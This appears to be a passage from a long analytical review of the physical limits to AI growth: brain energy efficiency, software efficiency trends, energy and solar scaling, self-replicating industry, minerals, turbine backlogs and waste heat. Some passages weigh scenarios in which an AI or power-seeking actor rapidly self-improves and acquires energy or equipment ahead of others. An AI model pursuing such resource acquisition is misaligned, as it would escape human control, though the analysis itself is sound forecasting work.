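The figure of ten may be too low even for conventional computers. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes the results of a 2023 contest for the best technical checks of Cannell's essay, which a reader organised and Cannell partly funded. The most damaging entries concerned the wiring. Cannell had put the minimum energy for sending a bit one millimetre down an ordinary wire at about 10 femtojoules (10^-14 joules). Ege Erdil, a co-author of the chip model by Ho and colleagues, suggested looking for a real cable that does better, and a contestant found one. If 1 watt enters 100 metres of this commercial coaxial cable, less than a tenth reaches the far end, but that is enough to carry up to 160 billion bits per second. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, more than 100 times below Cannell's minimum.

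Steven Byrnes, another winner, explained that the tile model is wrong because the voltage in a short wire on a chip rises almost simultaneously along its whole length. The wire's parts never hold separate bits, so passing the signal along erases nothing. The organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became "much more skeptical" and judged the tile model probably invalid. The organiser was a layman in these subjects, but the cable is on the market and anyone can check the arithmetic. However, the cable is far thicker than a nerve fibre or a wire on a chip, and wires on chips do use 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. The contestant attributes that energy use to engineering constraints, which a better designer might ease.

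The calculation for synapses doesn't rely on the tiles, but it depends heavily on the assumed precision. Each extra bit doubles the number of levels, which quadruples the number of particles. Cannell cites measurements that put the average synapse at around 5 bits. At that precision about 1,000 particles are enough, and the minimum energy falls by a factor of 64. He replies that a few very precise synapses would account for most of the energy, and that learning needs more precision than recall. Both claims are plausible, but neither shows that the right figure is 8 bits. If synapses have 5 bits of precision and wiring needs no energy, the brain would use between 1,000 and 10,000 times the minimum.

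Physicists who have considered the question expect a large gap between the brain and the Landauer limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert expects the same of signals travelling along nerve fibres, though he finds some other cell processes, such as building proteins, very efficient. Both compare the brain with the Landauer limit, so they contradict Cannell's original wording more than his later, narrower claim.

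Neurons may have little room to improve. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* quotes the Cambridge neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, who holds that thermodynamics links information, noise and energy in the brain. Bigger or faster brains made of neurons might soon run into that constraint, but it doesn't apply to every machine that thinks.

### What an efficient brain would mean for AI

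Cannell argues that no conventional machine can be much more efficient than the brain. He is mainly arguing against a scenario in which an AI slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code and becomes vastly more capable within days, on the hardware it already has. If that hardware allows little further improvement, nearly all the gain has to come from software. He doesn't claim that AI can never far surpass people, as he told critics in the discussion of DaemonicSigil's reply.

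A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* objected that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Another argued that a bird may use less energy per mile than a jet, but an airline cares about speed and passengers. Cannell accepted that energy would not be a tight constraint on the first human-level AI, but he thought it would be on a superintelligence. By his own figures in *Brain Efficiency*, an AI as capable as a person might need 1 kilowatt or less, and the world could run billions of them without dramatically increasing its energy production. Together, these AIs would be formidable even if each thought no better than a human.

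In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on speed. The fastest neurons fire about a hundred times per second, while transistors switch billions of times. Even if reproducing one nerve signal took a thousand switches in a row, they calculate, a digital mind could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

Cannell's figures allow a rough estimate of the power needed to run a mind 10,000 times faster than a human brain. In his analysis power use rises in proportion to speed, so a machine as efficient as the brain would need 10,000 × 20 watts, or 200 kilowatts. A machine the size of a brain would overheat, but this one could fill a building, because a signal takes about a millisecond to cross a brain and light travels 30 metres in a ten-thousandth of that time. Today's chips would need much more power, because they store data far from their arithmetic units. Cannell estimates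 that fetching the data for a single brain-sized network would take 300 kilowatts at human speed. Ten thousand times that is 3 gigawatts, the output of about three large nuclear reactors. He also doubts that existing chips could run one mind that fast, and expects them to run many copies at ordinary speed instead.

### An energy bill based on brain simulation

Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan, of the NeuroLinx Research Institute in California, reached a far more restrictive conclusion. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that no country could power a superintelligence built from present-day chips. They estimate its consumption as

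E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

where E_brain is the 12 watts they assign to a human brain, f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same work, G is the number of people the AI has to match, and s is the margin by which it has to beat them. They set G at 8 billion, the population of the world. They set s at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

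The estimate depends almost entirely on f, which Stiefel and Coggan took from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. A supercomputer drawing 270 kilowatts simulated 10 million neurons and needed more than eight hours for each second of brain activity. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating it at that speed would take 2.7 gigawatts. Simulating it in real time would take 30,000 times as much power. From this they obtain f = 2.7 × 10^13 and a total of 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2 per cent of the Sun's output. Matching one person, with the same margin of 3, would take 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

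Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, not the 9 × 10^8 printed in the paper, so f should be a quarter of the stated value. The correction changes little because the numbers are so large.

The assumption behind f matters much more. Stiefel and Coggan accept that an AI need not copy the brain's biology, but insist that it must carry out the same amount of computation, just as pulling a cart takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. But the computation needed to simulate a machine in detail is a poor measure of the work the machine does. Programs that model a chip's circuits electrically run many orders of magnitude slower than the chip. By Stiefel and Coggan's reasoning, the chip would count as vastly more efficient than an identical chip running the model.

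Reversing the roles in this method gives the opposite answer. A person who takes a minute to multiply two three-digit numbers uses about 1,200 joules of brain energy, enough for an H100 to perform more than 10^15 multiplications of similar precision. People don't think by imitating chips, so this comparison doesn't show that brains are bad at thinking.

AI systems have since done difficult intellectual work using far less power than the equation predicts. With G and s both set to 1, it gives 3.2 × 10^14 watts for a single human-level mind, nearly a hundred times the world's electricity supply. Genewein and colleagues list AI achievements up to 2026, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Yet Forethought estimates that all the world's AI chips together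 used only 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of global electricity in early 2025. Stiefel and Coggan might answer that these achievements fall short of full human intelligence, which in their view includes agency and the ability to adapt. Even so, much difficult intellectual work clearly doesn't require simulating neurons.

The paper invites readers to use other values. If a brain does 10^15 multiplications per second, the top of Cannell's range, and a Rubin chip does 2 × 10^12 per joule, then matching the brain's arithmetic takes 500 watts, and f is about 42. To count as a superintelligence, an AI also needs to outthink only a group of tens of thousands of experts, not every person alive.

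| Value of f | People to match (G) | Energy per second, with s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × 10^13 | 8 billion | 7.8 × 10^24 W |
| 2.7 × 10^13 | 1 | 9.7 × 10^14 W |
| 42 | 8 billion | 12 terawatts |
| 42 | 50,000 | 75 megawatts |
| 42 | 1 | 1.5 kilowatts |

The 75-megawatt figure is a low estimate because it leaves out the energy for fetching data and assumes that the chips are always busy. If accounting for both raised it a hundredfold, the AI would need 7.5 gigawatts, about 0.6 per cent of American generating capacity. The bigger uncertainty is whether anyone can write software that uses each operation as efficiently as the brain does.

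### How fast software has improved

Researchers measure software progress by tracking how much computation it takes to reach a fixed test score as methods improve. A method that needs a third of the arithmetic also uses about a third of the energy.

Genewein and colleagues collect estimates of how quickly AI software has become more efficient. For image recognition, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, has fallen by a factor of about 3 each year. Studies of language models found a similar or faster rate, and a 2025 study across many tests estimated a factor of about 6. Over a decade, a yearly factor of 3 compounds to about 59,000, and a yearly factor of 6 to about 60 million. By comparison, AI chips have recently gained about 9 per cent a year in operations per joule at the same precision.

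Running a finished model has also become cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that software improvements make openly released models about three times as efficient to run each year. The price of reaching a given test score has fallen faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023, but competition and better hardware explain part of that fall, so it overstates the progress in software.

Most of the training gains came from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs, so a sudden stop is less likely than if they had depended on one lucky idea. However, the measurements only show how quickly the compute needed for a result falls once somebody has achieved it. The methods behind these gains may help less with things no AI can do yet.

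### How much further software could improve

No formula sets a limit on software efficiency the way Carnot's does for engines. Theorists have described an ideal learner, AIXI, which makes the fewest possible prediction errors on average across all the worlds a computer could simulate. But Genewein and colleagues explain that computers can only approximate AIXI, so nobody can calculate how many times more efficient today's training methods could become.

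The human brain offers a rougher comparison. Cannell calculates that a person taking in five words per second would reach about 10 billion words by old age. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about 100 billion words and understood much less. The comparison somewhat favors people, who also learn from sight, touch and conversation, but it suggests that much better learning methods exist.

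Forethought's estimate of about 13 orders of magnitude starts by comparing AI training with human learning. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second for about 30 years (10^9 seconds), a lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP. In February 2025, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assumed that training the future GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP, based on the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 being as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation in GPT-6 were as useful as one in the brain, the model would be 10^5 times less efficient at learning than a person, which accounts for the first five orders of magnitude in the estimate.

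The rest comes from ways to do better than the brain. People spend little of their lives on concentrated study, and much of what they take in is poor. Brains also had to fit in a skull and could communicate only through language. Davidson judges that such improvements could add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

So about eight of the 13 orders of magnitude are one researcher's judgement. The other five depend on a guess about an unreleased model and on assuming that each of its operations is worth as much as one of the brain's. A model also trains on far more than one lifetime of experience. Cannell suggests in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that GPT-4 may have trained on a thousand lifetimes' worth, and that it knows more facts than any person. If that breadth is worth a thousand lifetimes of learning, it accounts for three of the five orders.

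Cannell expects less room for improvement. He argues that the brain recognises a scene in under a hundred steps, close to the fewest possible, and that successful AI methods increasingly resemble the brain's. In the discussion of DaemonicSigil's reply, he calls this argument "softer and less quantitative" than his case about energy. The argument also concerns the tasks brains evolved for. In a footnote to *Brain Efficiency*, he grants that brains are probably inefficient at newer tasks, such as multiplying large numbers. Brains did not evolve to design chips or write software either.

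A gain of nine orders of magnitude, the low end of Forethought's range, would take 19 years if software efficiency improved threefold a year and 12 years if it improved sixfold. A gain of thirteen orders of magnitude would take 27 years at the slower rate and 17 at the faster. These estimates assume that the pace holds, and the main objection is to that assumption.

### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that improvement gets progressively harder because researchers find the easy ideas first. The chip industry needed about 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling chip density in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that capability may lag far behind computing power. In chess, exponential increases in computation have brought only linear gains in playing strength. If so, a ten-trillion-fold gain in effective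 compute would produce a much smaller gain in ability.

Progress may not slow down as efficiency gains get harder, because AI could also supply more research. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of them that existing chips can run. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, each arrives sooner than the last. If the first takes six months, ten doublings take just under two years. If each instead takes three times as much work as the last, ten doublings take 57 years.

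Thorstad's example falls on the fast side of that line. An 18-fold rise in researchers over some twenty doublings of chip density means each doubling took only about 15 per cent more work than the last. But software may be harder to improve than chips, and this simple model leaves out two obstacles. Researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's efforts, and experiments need computing time, which better ideas alone do not provide. Genewein and colleagues, who cite Thorstad, expect this kind of growth to level off eventually, but say nobody knows when.

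### Limits that nobody had proved

An assumed limit on software efficiency may also be only a conjecture, as it is for multiplication. The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the best possible method would take about n log n steps, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that takes about that many.

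On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that takes very slightly fewer than n log n steps, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (October 2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*. Nobody had proved that n log n was the best possible, though Harvey (October 2026) writes in a note on the new algorithm that experts had widely believed it.

OpenAI also beat n log n for the Fourier transform, which engineers use in everything from phones to medical scanners to split a signal into its frequencies. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that n log n steps are necessary if the method multiplies only by numbers below a fixed size, but his proof did not cover methods without that restriction. On 24 November OpenAI settled the question for circuits that only add numbers and multiply them by constants. Andreas Maier (December 2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, reports that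 about n√(log n) operations are enough and that no such circuit can use fewer. A computer has checked the proof.

The practical gain is small. For a signal with a million points, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the new method would be at most 4.5 times as fast if each step took equally long. New methods of this kind usually add enough extra work to cancel the saving. Harvey and van der Hoeven proved their 2019 result only for numbers with far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Multiplying very long numbers faster would also do little for AI, because AI chips mostly multiply numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

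Engineers now know how much further the Fourier transform can be improved in that type of circuit. Nobody has proved a comparable minimum for training an AI, so Forethought's estimate of 13 orders of magnitude could be much too high or too low.

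## Calculations of how far energy and industry could be scaled up

Better chips and software raise the value of each unit of energy, but an actor can also get more output by using more energy and more machines, and physical limits leave a great deal of room for that. Civilisation uses about 20 terawatts, or 2 × 10^13 watts (Murphy gives 18 terawatts, and Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* gives 20). Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, some 8,500 times as much. The Sun's total output is 3.8 × 10^26 watts (Greenspun 2025, *Our AI overlords will need more power than the Sun generates*), about two billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

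At the historical pace, energy use would take centuries to reach these ceilings. Murphy takes 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold per century, as the typical growth rate of the recent past. At that rate, energy use would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 400 years and the Sun's entire output in about 1,300. He offers this as proof that the growth must stop, not as a forecast. But anyone who could expand much faster than 2.3 per cent a year could still increase energy use by a factor of thousands before reaching these ceilings.

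### Adding up the orders of magnitude

Forethought uses energy budgets like these to estimate how much further AI could go. Effective compute is the product of energy used, operations per joule and software efficiency, so the orders of magnitude gained in each can be added.

| Source of growth | Factor | Orders of magnitude | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10^12 to 10^13 | 12 to 13 | mostly judgement |
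| Chips near the Landauer limit | 10^6 | 6 | a physical limit, with an optimistic count of erased bits |
| Energy captured on Earth | 3,000 | 3.5 | measured sunlight, assumed coverage |
| AI's share of electricity | 100 | 2 | estimated present share, assumed future share |
| Energy captured in space | 10^9 | 9 | measured output of the Sun, assumed capture |

Energy on Earth and AI's share together give a factor of 300,000, which Forethought rounds down to 5 orders of magnitude. With 13 orders for software, the total is 13 + 6 + 5 = 24 orders on Earth, or 33 with all the Sun's energy. The current version of the estimate lowers the software figure to 12, so the totals are 23 and 32.

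More than half of the 24 orders of magnitude come from software, where the evidence is weakest. The energy figures are easier to check. Three thousand times present energy use is 6 × 10^16 watts. Clouds and air stop nearly half of incoming sunlight, so only about 9 × 10^16 watts reach the surface. Collecting 6 × 10^16 watts would take panels about 65 per cent efficient covering the whole planet, including the oceans. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, from a 2026 series of technical posts on automated growth, calculates that solar panels on all land would deliver about 6 × 10^15 watts, which is only 300 times present energy use.

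The gap is smaller if the baseline is electricity use, as it is in the estimate of AI's share. The world uses about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, so 6 petawatts would be about 1,700 times as much. A factor of 3,000 is still too high, but by less than a factor of two. However, reaching 6 petawatts would require covering every field and city with panels, which few people would agree to.

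The billionfold gain from space is arithmetically conservative, since the Sun emits about six billion times the 6 × 10^16 watts assumed for Earth, but the estimate simply assumes that the engineering is feasible. Collectors surrounding the Sun at the Earth's distance would have an area of 2.8 × 10^23 square metres. At one kilogram per square metre, building them would take most of Mercury's mass.

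Forethought's estimate of AI's share of the world's electricity needs updating. Its figure for early 2025, 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, assumes that AI used 10 to 20 per cent of data-centre electricity. Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith, whose work is discussed in *The Kelvin Limit* (dshr, 2026), put AI at 1.5 per cent in 2024, growing by about 15 per cent a year. But that is the usual estimate for all data centres, so AI's own share must have been smaller. At that growth rate, data centres would use nearly 2 per cent in 2026. If AI still accounts for 10 to 20 per cent of this, its share is 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. If AI has grown to half of data-centre use, its share is about 1 per cent. Reaching the 10 to 30 per cent that Forethought considers possible would then be a 10- to 75-fold increase instead of a 100-fold one. This reduces the remaining room for growth by at most one order of magnitude, and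 only because AI has already used some of it.

Total computation could still grow by a large factor under much more cautious assumptions. If software never improves again and chips gain only the factor of 145 left in conventional designs, covering all land with solar panels and giving a fifth of the electricity to AI could still increase total computation by a factor of 5 million to 25 million. With panels on a twentieth of the land, the factor would be at least 200,000.

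### Machines that build more machines

These totals don't include how long the growth would take, which Davidson and Hadshar (2025) try to estimate in *The Industrial Explosion*. Today a firm can order more machines but cannot manufacture workers to run them, so the number of people limits how fast production can grow. Once robots can do all physical work, robots and factories can build more robots and factories. This requires the whole network of mines, mills and assembly plants to be able to reproduce itself, though no single robot has to.

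Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers before robots replace them. They estimate that better instructions would double the average worker's output, better management would triple the output of firms, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Together these gains would multiply physical output by about ten. After that, growth would depend on how quickly robots and factories could double.

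Davidson and Hadshar base one of their two estimates of the doubling time on American manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, the existing stock would double in about two years. The calculation ignores the cost of labour, but automated plants could run day and night, and Davidson and Hadshar think this would more than make up for it. They also allow for a further two- to fourfold gain from better direction by AI, which brings the estimate to a year or less.

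Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock, and twice as productively per hour, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But a rapidly growing robot population would soon need new factories, and building those in weeks would be extremely expensive, so they lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about one year because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

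The payback calculation is the weaker of the two, as the paper acknowledges. It values a robot's work at present wages, which would fall if robots became plentiful, and a robot can earn back its price without producing the parts for another one. Elsewhere, the paper gives a more cautious estimate, that initial doubling times are likely to be "on the order of a few years".

### Testing the one-year figure

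Davidson and Hadshar take their capital figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). The paper prints them in billions, which must be a mistake for trillions, since $5.4 billion would barely pay for one large chip factory. The ratio is the same either way. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which also draws on BEA data, puts private plant and equipment in the US at about $27 trillion, or $34 trillion with public infrastructure such as roads and water systems. At $5.4 trillion, manufacturing would account for about a fifth of the private total. That is plausible for an industry that produces a tenth of GDP and uses a lot of machinery, though the two figures come from different years.

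A more serious problem is that factories depend on capital they don't own. They buy ore, electricity and transport from industries that would have to double as well. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes these industries in its calculation by using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of per cent.

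A simple example shows how to get a growth rate from such tables. Suppose an economy's machines produce new machines worth 70 per cent of their own value each year, after paying for all materials and energy, while 10 per cent of the old ones wear out. The stock can then grow at 60 per cent a year. If every new machine goes straight to work, the stock doubles in ln 2 / 0.6, or about 1.2 years. Binder made the same calculation for 402 American industries at once and looked for the mix that grows fastest.

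*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives the technical details and adds the complications step by step. It assumes that robots cost $30,000 each and that the only new technology is AI that can do people's work.

| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Factories run as hard as in a national emergency | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining also becomes twice as capital-intensive, and new capital takes one to six months to enter service | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
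| The same, with every plant running 168 hours a week | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Emergency operation and delays, with people consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is encouraging, but it is not independent confirmation because both calculations start from American accounts and assume that robots can do everything. Tables for other rich countries give similar growth rates. The economists Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed models of growth under AI, also find that self-replicating machines would raise growth dramatically, even if they invented nothing.

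The one-year figure applies to an economy already reorganized for growth. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow that fast. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again. Robots would also start from a very low base. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* counts about 16,000 humanoid robots built in 2025. Production has been doubling every six months, but the supply of reducers, a type of high-precision gear, currently limits it to around 500,000 a year. At the recent pace, manufacturers would reach that limit after five doublings, or two and a half years, unless the supply of gears had grown by then.

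This sort of bottleneck could be hard to see in national tables. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* objected that advanced chips, which depend on a long and intricate supply chain, might hold everything else back. The reply was that chips are a small part of the capital required, so the economy could afford to spend far more on them. But more spending cannot always make a complex industry grow faster, and the tables would not show a shortage of lithography machines if they grouped them with simpler equipment.

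### Faster doublings

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doublings to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. In most industries they looked at, costs halve after production doubles one to ten times. For robots, they estimate one to five doublings. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can produce them twice as fast.

Shrinking doubling times have a large effect on timing. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. However many doublings followed, the total would never exceed six years. If the doubling time halved only after every five doublings, the total would stay below ten years.

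This process cannot continue indefinitely. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that a twentieth of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10^14 robots at 100 watts each, the same power a human body uses. Reaching that number from fewer than 100,000 humanoids would take 30 doublings. Depending on how fast costs fell, the last doubling would take a few days, a few hours or less than a second. The last figure is impossible, which shows that such curves are unreliable when extrapolated over nine orders of magnitude. They therefore use biology as a guide to the maximum speed. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so they suggest a fastest doubling time of days or weeks for machines.

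That would still require material for 10^14 robots, which at 50 kilograms each would weigh 5 trillion tonnes, nearly 60 times the iron in known reserves. Davidson and Hadshar answer that the human body consists of abundant elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, so a capable robot need not be made of scarce ones. The human body is evidence that such a robot is physically possible, but nobody knows how to manufacture one.

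*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* calculates how energy limits the speed of economic growth. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, it takes ten days to produce as much energy as was used to make it. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow by more than a tenth per day, however good its robots are. Today's silicon panels take about a year to produce the energy used to make them. An automated economy that switched to solar power with current technology would double in about 1.4 years, compared with 0.6 years for one that burned fossil fuels.

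A panel designed for growth could do much better. Most of the material in an ordinary panel is there to make it last 25 years outdoors, but in an economy that doubled every few months, a panel would have to last only one year. The post describes a system of thin panels with storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line that would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. The system could double in about 16 days, including the factories that make the panels and the delays in building them.

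The design is untested and relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale. But it bears directly on the efficiency argument, because using less material shortens the energy payback time from a year to ten days without making any smelter more efficient. Making every material in the system with the thermodynamic minimum of energy would shorten it further, to three days.

### Doubts about explosive growth

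In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond doubts that AI will ever bring sustained growth of 30 per cent a year, which would double the economy every two to three years. He is replying partly to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review that puts the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even.

Hammond mainly objects to the usual assumption in models of explosive growth that doubling the machines and AI workers doubles output. If output rises by even slightly less, growth eventually fades. He expects diminishing returns to scale because they appear almost everywhere else in economics. Like Thorstad, he also argues that ideas get harder to find, citing research showing that American researchers' productivity halves every 13 years.

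The point about ideas does not apply to Binder's calculation, which assumes no research. An economy can build a second steelworks from the plans of the first. The general point about diminishing returns still applies, because land, ore and sunlight do not double when the machines do. How soon these limits matter depends on how much of each resource is unused, and the use of sunlight could grow by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

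Hammond also questions whether demand would keep up with output. However efficient a pizzeria becomes, people eventually want something other than pizza. If owners spent all their income on building more capital, he expects that production would exceed demand and profits would collapse, leaving something like China's empty housing developments. This is a good reason to doubt that GDP, which depends on what people will pay for, would grow by 30 per cent a year for long. It is less relevant to an actor seeking power, whose demand for weapons, computers or factories does not depend on what consumers want. Binder adds that countries and firms would have to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another.

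Jobs that are hard to automate would slow growth less than one might expect. Binder reasons that if people still had to do one task in twenty, those freed from the other nineteen could take it over, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers.

Institutions are a more serious obstacle. Hammond compares explosive growth to a car that accelerates from 60 to 600 miles per hour in four seconds, and thinks it would involve massive violations of property rights. Binder accepts that regulations will slow deployment but thinks some country would always allow it, because the rewards would be so large. Neither has much evidence, since no government has faced the choice.

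### Minerals, permits and equipment

Minerals usually become more expensive as they run short. Copper miners worked ore containing about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and work ore containing about 0.5 per cent today. Halving the copper content roughly doubles the rock they must process for the same amount of copper. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that a tenfold larger economy would need about 3.3 times as much mining capital per tonne of copper. Binder puts mining at only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only a little.

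Oil is different, because people burn most of it. Expanding the capital stock to five times its present size with today's methods would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, but only about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Rapid growth would therefore soon require other fuels or a switch to electricity.

Very large-scale solar power would run into its own mineral limits. The figures below, in millions of tonnes, are for the lightweight system in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*. Reserves are deposits that miners can work profitably today, while resources also include known deposits that may become worth mining.

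| Element | Needed for 100 terawatts | For 1 petawatt | For 6 petawatts | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | not given |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 |

The post concludes that copper would begin to run short only after panels covered most of the land, but its own figures suggest that copper needs would exceed known resources at about 1.7 petawatts, with little more than a quarter of the land covered. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, since it conducts well and is abundant, and seawater contains plenty of iodine. Minerals therefore seem unlikely to stop growth before energy use has risen at least tenfold, and substitutes could push that limit much higher.

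Sometimes regulation, rather than the efficiency of machines, limits how far industry can grow. Nodules on one part of the Pacific seabed contain about 270 million tonnes of nickel, roughly twice the reserves on land. As of 2025, nobody was mining them commercially because the International Seabed Authority had not finished writing the rules.

Power equipment is in short supply. In July, GE Vernova was already taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). In August, Siemens Energy's customers faced waits of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). The two companies' gas turbine backlogs together equal about 15 per cent of American generating capacity. Data centres account for part of the demand. The United States has more than 40 per cent of the world's data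 centres, and Van de Graaf (2025) notes that they still rely heavily on natural gas.

Manufacturers are expanding gradually. Siemens Energy plans to have 50 per cent more capacity by 2030 to make transformers, which change the voltage of electricity for transmission and use. At that pace, its capacity would take about seven years to double. In November the company said high turbine demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). GE Vernova's orders are strong but have slowed (Industrial Info Resources, *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*).

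These backlogs are strong evidence against a sudden leap in energy supply over the next few years. An AI that became superintelligent tomorrow would have to wait for transformers or find a way to get them ahead of other customers. The backlogs are weaker evidence about an automated economy, in which robots could build and run extra turbine factories. An actor that wanted capacity regardless of profit also wouldn't need to worry about how long demand would last.

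### Waste heat

Energy use on Earth could not grow forever, even with unlimited fuel and equipment. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet can shed only by radiating it into space. The heat a body radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so if it absorbs 1 per cent more energy, that temperature rises by about a quarter of 1 per cent.

The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the other 1.2 × 10^17 watts. One per cent of that is 1.2 × 10^15 watts, or 60 times present energy use. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like a body at 255 K, so the extra heat would warm it by

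255 K × 0.01 / 4 ≈ 0.6 K

This estimate leaves out feedbacks: warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. The extra heat averages about 2.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Climate scientists expect roughly 0.8 K of eventual warming for each watt per square metre, so the total warming would be about 2 K.

| Heat added, as a multiple of present energy use | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks |
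|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.01 K |
| 60 | 1% | 0.6 K |
| 300 | 5% | 3 K |
| 3,000 | 50% | 27 K |

At 2.3 per cent growth a year, energy use would take nearly 180 years to rise 60-fold. If it doubled every year, it would take six. Murphy calculates that at the slower rate the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Nachtrieb and Smith put this 67 years away at AI's recent growth rate of 15 per cent, which assumes that the whole world's energy use grows at that rate from now on. If the growth started from the energy used by data centres alone, it would take about a century.

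The source of the energy makes a large difference. Fossil fuels, fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise stay stored in matter. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" because they only redirect energy that the Earth already receives. That is nearly right for wind, but solar panels also change how much sunlight the ground absorbs.

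Suppose 100 units of sunlight fall on a desert that reflects 35 of them. A panel laid over the sand reflects only about 7, so the Earth absorbs 28 more units. If the panel is 20 per cent efficient, it adds 28 units of heat for every 20 units of electricity. A fusion or fission plant that turned 40 per cent of its heat into electricity would add 50 units of heat for the same amount of electricity. A more efficient panel adds less heat per unit of electricity, and one floating on dark ocean water adds almost none, since the water would have absorbed most of the light.

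Fusion or fission plants delivering 6 petawatts of electricity would release 15 petawatts of heat and warm the Earth by about 7.5 K before feedbacks. Solar panels covering all the land would deliver the same electricity and warm the Earth by perhaps 1 to 2 K. White surfaces elsewhere could offset some of this warming by reflecting more sunlight.

Moving the machines into orbit would keep their heat away from the Earth, but it would not make cooling easier. A satellite has no air or water around it to carry heat away, so it has to radiate all of it. At 300 K, each square metre of radiator sheds about 460 watts from each side. A one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of panels radiating from both sides, in addition to its solar collectors.

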